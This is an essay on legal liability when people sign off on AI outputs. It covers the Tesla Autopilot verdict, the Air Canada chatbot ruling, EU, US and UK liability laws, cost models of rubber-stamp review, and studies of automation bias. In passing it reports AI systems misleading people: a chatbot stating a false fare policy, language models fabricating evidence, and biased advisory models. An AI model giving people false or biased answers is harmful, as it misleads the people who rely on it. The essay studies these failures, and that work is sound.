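Tesla argued that it didn't have to warn drivers about the danger of not watching the road because that danger was obvious. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might not be obvious given the product's name and the claims that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had made for it. In an internal Tesla survey, nearly 7% of respondents believed the name meant the cars could drive themselves. The same reasoning could count against a developer that advertises its dosing software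 as more accurate than any pharmacist and later blames a pharmacist for trusting it.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025).

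Marquette's article also notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing from Tesla. A developer could therefore owe nothing when the person supervising its system is killed, even if the same design would cost it $243 million when a bystander is killed.

In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is dated 9 July.

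The plaintiffs had said that the car should have included limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies argue that these features weren't standard in 2019, and that punishing a company for adding one safety feature but not three more will discourage it from adding any. The brief makes a good point about braking, because a car that stops for imaginary hazards may be hit from behind. It is less persuasive about the camera, because a company that relies on a person to catch its system's mistakes can reasonably be expected to check that the person is watching, at least after 23 strikeouts.

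Lawyers should be careful about applying the 67% figure to an office. McGee was speeding as well as not looking, which probably increased his share. But Autopilot kept driving unless he intervened, whereas the pharmacist's dose couldn't reach the child until she approved it, so a jury might blame her more for actively approving it. The verdict does show that jurors can find a supervisor mostly responsible and still make the developer pay a great deal.

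### When nobody checked the answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot's answer that no employee had approved. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline's actual policy, published on another page of its website, didn't allow the discount after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt's claim.

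British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

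The Air Canada ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. The airline had no defence in the fact that no employee had reviewed the answer. If an employee had approved the same wrong answer, the airline would have been responsible for that mistake too, and would probably have owed the same C$650.88.

California has since barred a similar defence. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In the hospital case, the developer couldn't defend itself in a Californian court by saying that its model had acted by itself, but it could still argue that the pharmacist should have caught the error. AB 316 may even encourage that argument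 by removing an alternative. AB 2575, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have ruled out much of that argument in healthcare.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

In the EU, the pharmacist's approval will matter less if a family sues the developer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which will therefore apply to some hospital software for years.

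Under the directive, a third party's fault doesn't reduce what a developer owes an injured person. If a Florida jury gave the dosing software's developer 33% of the blame, the family would get $165,000 from it and have to pursue the hospital for the rest. Under the directive, if the software were defective, the developer would owe the family the full $500,000 and could then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. A court may reduce the award only if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was also at fault.

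The family would still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But according to a commentary on Mondaq, defendants must disclose relevant evidence they hold once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the case plausible. Courts can limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

The directive also tells courts to presume a defect in three situations:

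- the developer fails to disclose the evidence it was required to disclose
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

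Poor conditions for review could count against the developer under the rule on mandatory safety requirements. From August 2028, Article 14 of the AI Act will require high-risk medical devices to allow effective human oversight. If the dosing software was such a device and hid the child's weight from the pharmacist, the family could argue that the software broke Article 14 and that the court should therefore presume it defective.

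The directive has two large gaps, discrimination and purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but it doesn't help an applicant whose loan a bank wrongly refused. In *AI liability in Europe*, Botero Arcila asks who should compensate someone when an AI tool supervised by an HR professional discriminates against them: the developer, the company that bought the tool or the professional's employer. Liability for that kind of harm depends on discrimination law, data protection law or national rules on fault.

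It also does little for a claim against the hospital, which didn't make the software. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. A family that blames the hospital's staffing will therefore have to rely on national law, which may give them much less help with evidence.

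### Signing without control

The pharmacist may become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but in Elish's account, blaming the operator protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that usually flew itself, and they received much of the public blame.

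In a more recent case, discussed in the Harvard law journal JOLT Digest, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had behaved badly, but Uber could have foreseen the inattention, because people are known to lose concentration when they monitor a system that rarely fails.

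The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a human shouldn't deflect accountability for a system's decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* similarly objects to "scapegoating" people for failures that are often beyond their control. Neither warning gives a judge a way to decide when the reviewer is to blame.

In a paper on Spanish and French law, Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that fault should depend on whether the reviewer had a material capacity to control the process and used it. This capacity requires access to relevant information, an understanding of how the system works, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. The paper's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026).

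The pharmacist may have had the power to reject the dose and understood the software well in general. But if the screen hid the child's weight, she lacked information, and if she had nine seconds per order, she had no real chance to contradict the software. Silva Urdaneta would not automatically make the hospital or the developer pay instead. The court should ask who controlled the conditions that mattered. The developer would have controlled the screen, and the hospital the workload. The family would still have to prove that those conditions caused the injury, or at least deprived the child of a chance of avoiding it. Breaking the AI Act's oversight rules could help show a lack of reasonable care, but would not by itself create liability.

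There is a serious case for blaming the person who signed anyway. Other people take a signature to mean that someone has checked, and a nurse gives a drug partly because a pharmacist approved it. A pharmacist who had no time to look was best placed to know that, and she could have refused to sign. Excusing her might reward reviewers who never learn how their tools work, since they could later plead ignorance. Blaming the signer is also easy to apply as a rule, because a court can find out who signed in a minute, but might need years and several expert witnesses to work out who controlled the workload, the screen and the model.

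This argument is convincing for people who control their own work. A lawyer who takes on too many cases can turn some away, and a senior doctor can often insist on a longer appointment. The argument is much weaker for an employee who would lose her job if she left 500 orders unsigned. Silva Urdaneta's test accounts for that difference better than a rule based on signatures, but it needs far more evidence.

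### Who kept the records?

The hospital may not be able to show how its own software arrived at the dose. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, explains that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect an AI service to their own software often log inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the settings that shaped the result. Several suppliers may hold pieces of this information, and an update can change the system before anyone complains.

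The hospital's log might show that the software received a weight of "44" and proposed a dose, and that the pharmacist approved it at 3:12 p.m. An expert would need to know whether the hospital's records system dropped the word "pounds" or the model failed to account for it. The fault may lie with whoever connected the two systems if the word was dropped, or with the model's developer if it wasn't. If nobody kept the prompt, the expert may never find out which happened.

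The jury in *Benavides* had unusually good evidence about the driver's conduct. The car had logged McGee's speed, the alerts he received and his earlier strikeouts. The plaintiffs still accused Tesla of withholding or destroying some of the data. According to Tesla's motion, the judge found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case, but let the jury hear about the dispute anyway.

Few employers know as much about their reviewers as Tesla knew about McGee. A hospital could record how long each order stayed on the pharmacist's screen and whether she opened the patient's file. Those records would protect a careful pharmacist, but they could also be used to prove that the hospital knew she had nine seconds per order. Cigna's scorecards similarly recorded how fast its doctors worked. An employer that expects to be sued may prefer not to collect such records.

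The EU's disclosure rule only partly removes that temptation, because a defendant can disclose only the evidence it has. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, while an injured person generally has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive. Unless a rule on medical records required the hospital to keep the log of the child's dose for longer, it might be able to delete the log before the family found a lawyer.

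## How liability shields change the amount of checking

A liability shield could give a hospital a reason to record how long its pharmacist looks at each order, if the hospital had to produce those records to qualify. But if any signature qualifies, the hospital is protected even when the pharmacist only clicks to approve the order.

### What a deployer pays per output

A deployer pays for each review and for its part of the harm from errors that the reviewer misses:

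cost per output = cost of review + (error rate × share of errors missed × loss per error × share of the loss the deployer bears)

Suppose 2% of a system's outputs contain a harmful error, and each error costs somebody $5,000. A real review costs $6 and catches 60% of the errors, while clicking "approve" without reading costs $0.20 and catches none. If the deployer bears the whole loss, skipping review costs it an average of about $100 per output. Real review costs it $46, which is $6 for the review plus an average of $40 for the errors that get through, so even a deployer that only wants to save money will review.

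Suppose a law cuts the deployer's share of the loss to 5% whenever a person has signed. The click then costs the deployer $0.20 plus 5% of $100, or $5.20, while real review costs $6 plus 5% of $40, or $8. If the law instead protects only a deployer that can prove a real review, a deployer that only clicks bears the whole loss.

| Deployer's cost per output | No shield | Any signature earns the shield | Only a proven review earns the shield |
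|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Click | $100.20 | $5.20 | $100.20 |
| Real review | $46 | $8 | $8 |

Under the signature rule, a deployer saves $28,000 over 10,000 outputs by clicking to approve them instead of reviewing them properly. This lets through 120 more errors. The deployer pays 5% of the cost of those errors, and other people bear the remaining $570,000.

A shield can be generous without having this effect. With these numbers, real review stays cheaper than clicking "approve" without checking as long as the deployer bears more than about 10% of the loss. Some deployers already bear less than that without any statute, as Cigna did with its PxDx denials, because few victims complain.

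A shield for proven review has two weaknesses. First, if a deployer can fake the proof for an extra dollar, the click costs $6.20 and is the cheapest choice again. Second, the shield removes most of the reason to do better than the law requires. Suppose a $10 review would catch 80% of errors. An unprotected deployer would choose it because its total cost would fall from $46 to $30. A protected deployer would stay with the $6 review because switching would raise its total cost from $8 to $11, so the people who write the shield's condition largely decide how much checking happens.

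### The doctor in between

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, American drug makers can warn the doctor instead of the patient. The doctrine may already partly shield developers of medical software from claims about missing warnings. A developer may be able to use it if its software suggests a dose inside the hospital's records system and a doctor decides. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains that the clinician's own duties come from malpractice and informed consent law.

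The doctrine assumes that the doctor can judge the danger. If a label warns that a drug causes bleeding in one patient in a hundred, a doctor can weigh that risk against the patient's history. But a warning that a language model sometimes invents evidence doesn't help the doctor tell whether it has done so this time. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that a clinician under realistic working conditions is less able than the developer to detect a fluent but fabricated chain of evidence. If so, the doctrine makes the clinician responsible for catching errors that the developer is better able to detect.

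The defence also gives developers a reason to keep a doctor in the process, whether or not the doctor has time to think. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* warns companies that they could lose the defence if their AI bypasses physicians, for example by identifying normal scans so that no physician needs to read them. A cautious developer might send every scan to a radiologist instead. That produces more signatures but could leave the radiologist less time for the scans that show a tumour.

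Courts have said little about how this applies to AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers. *Machine learning in medicine* describes a 2018 case about older decision-support software. The software recommended two weight-loss drugs that were unsafe for the patient, her doctor prescribed them, and she died. A medical expert blamed the doctor for failing to act as a learned intermediary between the software and the patient. The trial court found that the expert didn't know enough about programming and ruled for both the doctor and the software company, so neither bore any of the loss until an appeal reversed the ruling.

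### The RISE Act

The proposed federal *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act; U.S. Congress, 2025) would go much further than the learned intermediary doctrine. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. The immunity would override state law. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025.

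To qualify, a developer would have to do three things before release:

- publish a "model card" covering the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations
- publish the "model specification", meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden ones
- give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes.

The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed that deadline, it would lose immunity only for later harm that the delay caused. The immunity would cover ordinary carelessness, because the bill's definition of an error includes false outputs that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, but it would not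 cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, presents the bill as clarifying that professionals must verify outputs and stand behind their advice, but no operative clause requires this verification. The bill relies on the duties professionals already have, and its conditions concern what the developer publishes.

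The definition of "learned professional" may create one exception. It covers someone who, among other things, "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". A patient could argue that a doctor who accepted four hundred recommendations unread didn't meet this definition, so the developer wasn't immune. The developer would reply that the phrase describes the profession, not a doctor's conduct on one occasion. If the patient's argument succeeded, the developer's protection would depend on whether doctors actually reviewed the recommendations, and developers might start to care about their customers' caseloads.

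The bill probably wouldn't make hospitals check less. Suppose courts would otherwise put 70% of the loss on the hospital and 30% on the developer. In the model, a real review prevents $60 of harm per output, which saves the hospital $42. If the developer became immune and the hospital had to bear the whole loss, the review would save the hospital $60. Either way, the hospital has good reason to spend $6 on the review.

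The shield would more likely do harm by weakening the developer's incentive to reduce errors. Suppose the developer could halve the error rate for $5 per output, which would prevent another $20 of harm even after the hospital's review. A developer that bears 30% of the loss would save $6, so it would make the improvement. An immune developer would save nothing and so would have no liability reason to spend the $5. The hospital might pay extra for the better product if it could recognise it, and the model card is supposed to help with that. This is a reasonable argument for the bill, but average test results may not show how a product performs on one hospital's patients.

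The immunity applies only if the client engages the professional and relies on the professional's advice. A patient doesn't engage an insurer's medical director, so a developer whose software recommends denials would probably not be immune. The developer of the bank's loan tool probably wouldn't be either, because a bank employee who processes applications isn't acting as the applicant's professional adviser.

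The bill's stated start date, 1 December 2025, has passed. In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

### AB 2575 was hardly a shield

California's AB 2575, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September, would have helped health workers mainly by barring developers and hospitals from arguing that they were not liable because a worker had failed to override the software. The bill's final version still included that clause, according to the digest in the CalMatters database.

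The nurse or pharmacist could still have been liable. The June text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) let defendants present evidence of other people's fault, so a jury could have divided the loss. If a jury put 40% of the fault on the developer for the wrong dose that caused the child $500,000 of harm, the developer would owe $200,000. If the developer also had a one-in-four chance of persuading the court that the pharmacist's approval broke the causal link, its expected liability would fall to $150,000. AB 2575 would have removed that $50,000 reduction, giving the developer slightly more reason to show the child's weight on the screen.

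National Nurses United (2026) supported the bill as a way to stop companies from scapegoating the health worker who used the tool. This is the fairness argument for protecting reviewers who don't control their own workload. If the problem is a shortage of time, protecting an employee would also do little to reduce checking, because the employer would remain liable and could still hire another pharmacist.

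A coalition of hospitals, doctors and health plans opposed AB 2575 in an August letter to senators, California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026). The coalition objected that workers could override potentially life-saving outputs without supervision, and that hospitals would risk liability for correcting a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. The bill's June text was narrower than these objections suggest. It would have protected workers only if they had met the standard of care and the override was the sole reason for the retaliation. A hospital could therefore still have disciplined a nurse for poor care, though it might have had to prove that this was its real reason.

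Newsom's veto message addressed only the retaliation rules. As Nonalgorithmic points out, it didn't discuss the clause on the override defence, so nobody knows whether he objected to it. Legislators could reintroduce that clause alone without facing the objection he did make. According to Johnson, the unions had pushed nine AI bills and lost only two, including AB 2575.

### A driver who doesn't have to watch

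The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car and no longer requires them to monitor it. Before authorising a car as self-driving, the government must be satisfied that it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, for example if it runs a red light. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for that instead.

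The user-in-charge still has duties, such as making sure the car is insured. If the car signals them to take over and they don't within the time allowed, they lose their immunity from that point. This is a much easier job than George McGee's in his Tesla, which was to watch the road the whole time.

Although the Act gives the user immunity, a separate law from 2018 requires the car's insurer to compensate people injured while the car was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

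Dropping the human check makes sense if the machine is good enough. In the model, a $6 review that catches 60% of errors isn't worth its cost once the error rate falls below 0.2%, even for a deployer that bears the whole loss. Under the British approach, a public authority decides in advance whether a system has reached that point. As of 2025, the government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027. Where any signature is enough to obtain the shield, each deployer in effect decides for itself whether its system is good enough, and nobody tells the people affected.

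### Protection with conditions attached

Texas passed a general AI law in 2025 that took effect in January 2026. A company that breaks it can avoid liability if it discovers the violation in certain ways, including through feedback, adversarial testing, or an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk management framework. This condition is sensible because a company has to look for faults to discover them. But the defence applies to cases that the state attorney general brings under the law, so it doesn't stop an injured patient from suing for negligence. The law also mainly bans intentional misuse, such as building a system in order to discriminate. The defence is therefore of little use to a hospital with an overworked pharmacist, and the law gives the hospital no reason to allow her more time to check AI outputs.

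Utah negotiates "regulatory mitigation agreements" with individual companies testing AI products. A company that agrees to safeguards can get reduced fines, time to fix violations or relief from particular state rules. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

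That requires real review before review can be dropped, which is better than an indefinite promise to have somebody click to approve. But even if doctors found no errors in the 250 cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. They would need about 1,500 error-free cases to be similarly confident that it was below 0.2%, the rate below which review stopped being worthwhile in the model. The right threshold for a real medicine depends on how much harm a wrong renewal does, and it should be much lower for a blood thinner than for a skin cream.

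California considered a liability shield that developers could earn through certification. An early version of SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models and applications, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury told developers that certification could become "a strategic asset that delivers legal protection and reputational advantage".

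The digest of the version that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 includes none of that protection. Legislators had removed the presumption and later reworked the scheme for approving private verifiers. The new law gives a state agency until January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations". A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). California is the third state with a law of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (WilmerHale, 2026).

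A developer could still show a court its favourable audit as evidence of care, but the judge wouldn't have to presume anything from it. This is probably better for reviewers, because a certificate describes the product as the auditor tested it and provides little information about its use in a hospital that gives its pharmacist 600 orders a shift.

### Washington after the midterms

The newer federal proposals mostly try to increase liability. In October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties are seeking civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that others misuse or that go rogue, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A Senate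 draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, it could displace some state rules on review and some state protections.

None of these proposals is law. As of mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but had not reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on company liability, among other things, for when they take over in January (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026, citing Reuters). President Trump could veto these bills.

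Making developers easier to sue could slightly weaken a hospital's reason to check, just as the RISE Act could slightly strengthen it. If the hospital's share of the loss fell from 70% to 50%, a real review would be worth $30 to it instead of $42, still well above the $6 cost. Shifting some of the loss between developer and deployer therefore affects review much less than cutting the deployer's share to almost nothing.

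### Do people take less care when nobody can sue them?

Supporters predict that liability shields will speed up adoption. Lummis's office argues that current law exposes developers to legal risk even when professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. The Californian hospitals predicted that AB 2575 would force them to reconsider using some tools. Both have an interest in the outcome, and their documents give no figures.

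A liability shield could still benefit patients if fear of lawsuits would otherwise keep a hospital from buying the software. Suppose doctors working without the software make errors in 3% of cases, at the same $5,000 each. That is $150 of harm per case, compared with $100 when they use the software and merely click to approve its outputs, and $40 when they really review them. A legislator who believed those numbers might accept even a badly designed shield. But requiring proof of review would achieve most of the adoption and much more of the safety, because the protected deployer would pay $8 per output instead of $5.20.

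A liability shield leaves people who are still harmed with less compensation unless someone else pays, whatever its effect on adoption. If the deployer is liable for 5% of the loss, a patient who loses $5,000 gets $250 from the deployer. Britain avoided this problem for self-driving cars by making the insurer pay first. The RISE Act has no such rule, so a patient whose doctor used the tool carefully might have nobody to sue.

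Direct evidence on AI liability shields is scarce, partly because most of the strong ones never became law. Studies of medical malpractice offer the closest comparison, and they disagree. In a 2019 paper, the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied US military hospitals, where active-duty patients couldn't sue over negligent care but their family members could. They found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the extra tests doctors order when patients can sue may therefore be wasteful, and some AI review might be too. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable harm in hospitals rose after several states capped malpractice damages.

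Both results can be right, since a doctor who worries less about lawsuits may skip useful second looks as well as unnecessary scans. But neither study included people who approve a machine's outputs.

Adding or removing liability may change the amount of checking less than expected. Hundreds of lawyers have filed fake citations despite the threat of sanctions. The model assumes that a deployer knows its error rate and compares costs, but a lawyer who trusts the software thinks the error rate is zero, so even a $0.20 click seems like a waste of money.

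## How many errors reviewers catch

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. In a simulated baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags that held a target from 50% to 1% made people miss targets four times as often, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. A better AI system makes errors rarer, so human reviewers may miss a larger share of those that remain.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. They found that people distinguish targets from other objects about as well when targets are rare as when they are common, but want more evidence before reporting a rare one. Professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers did not differ significantly from novices. The effect may be somewhat weaker than the pooled average, because smaller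 studies tended to report the largest effects. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people for *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

Those experiments used images, and reading a loan file is a different task. Still, an employee who expects to find nothing wrong will probably need stronger evidence before deciding that something is wrong. If so, it is too optimistic to assume that a real review catches 60% of errors however rare they are, as the model of liability shields did.

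Suppose the bank's system improves and its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the share of errors that the employee catches falls from 80% to 50%. In 10,000 files, the employee used to catch 800 errors and miss 200. Now the employee catches 50 and misses 50. Applicants are better off, but at $6 per review the bank pays $1,200 for each error caught, up from $75. The employee finds one error in every 200 files, which makes it hard to stay alert.

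### What an override rate hides

To find out whether review works, a deployer has to count the errors reviewers catch and the correct outputs they wrongly change. It then has to compare the results with how the system would have done alone and how the reviewers would have done without the system.

Suppose a bank's system decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly. An employee fixes 50 of its 100 errors but also reverses 60 correct decisions, which leaves 890 correct. If employees working alone would have got 800 right, the bank can truthfully say that the reviewed system makes fewer errors than employees did alone, even though the system would have made slightly fewer without the reviewer.

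In that example the employee overrode 11% of outputs, which might reassure an auditor looking for signs of independent judgement. A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. A rate of 2% could mean that the system is wrong 2% of the time and the employee catches every error, or that it is wrong 20% of the time and the employee catches a tenth of the errors. The bank could tell these apart by having a second team re-examine a random sample of files, including ones the employee approved.

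### Doctors who saw wrong answers

Experiments give cleaner evidence than office records because researchers can control which outputs are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a demonstration of automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

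Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from mid-2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors' leading diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the whole gap came from the three cases with wrong recommendations, the errors lowered accuracy on those cases by about 29 percentage points.

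The doctors in the trial had twelve and a half minutes per case, while Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per denial. Giving Cigna's doctors more time would help patients, but the trial suggests more time alone wouldn't be enough.

Half of the recommendations in the altered group were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a product. An error rate that high might have made the doctors suspicious. They would have less reason to suspect a tool that errs once in a hundred cases, and could miss a larger share of its errors.

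*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compares doctors' answers before and after they saw an AI's answer. The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw an answer with citations from CORA, an assistant built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

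When the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases, or about 65%. Copying CORA's answer every time would have got all 48 wrong. But the doctors would still have scored higher overall by doing so, because the study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

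The combination of a person and an AI beat either alone when the person was better at the task, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Two of the tasks they describe, both from a single experiment, fit that explanation, as do the dermatology questions.

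| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

The finding is a problem for laws that give a person the final decision. If AI systems become more accurate than their reviewers at more tasks, those reviewers will more often lower accuracy than raise it.

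There are reasons not to abolish review on this evidence. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most involved older kinds of AI. Measures of average accuracy usually weight every mistake equally, but a hospital might accept ten unnecessary second checks to prevent one fatal dose. Review also has purposes other than accuracy, such as hearing the applicant's side.

Combining separate judgments from people and AI can also improve accuracy. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Combining human and AI diagnoses was more accurate than using either kind alone, because people and machines made different mistakes, which cancelled out. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first is likely to move towards it, which reduces this benefit.

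### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

Reviewers are supposed to prevent discrimination as well as errors, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

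One group decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Both models were conventional prediction models, not language models.

Without a model, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair model they no longer did, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italian applicants. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

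The professionals ignored much of the model's advice, so automation bias doesn't explain this well. Even when the model's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. They often overruled it in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred, but its bias still shifted their choices on average. A bank could therefore show that its staff often override its system and still be passing on the system's discrimination.

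In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they represented their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A bank that wants employees to override biased scores would have to tell them so, and probably also explain how the bias tends to show up.

### Checking notes and code

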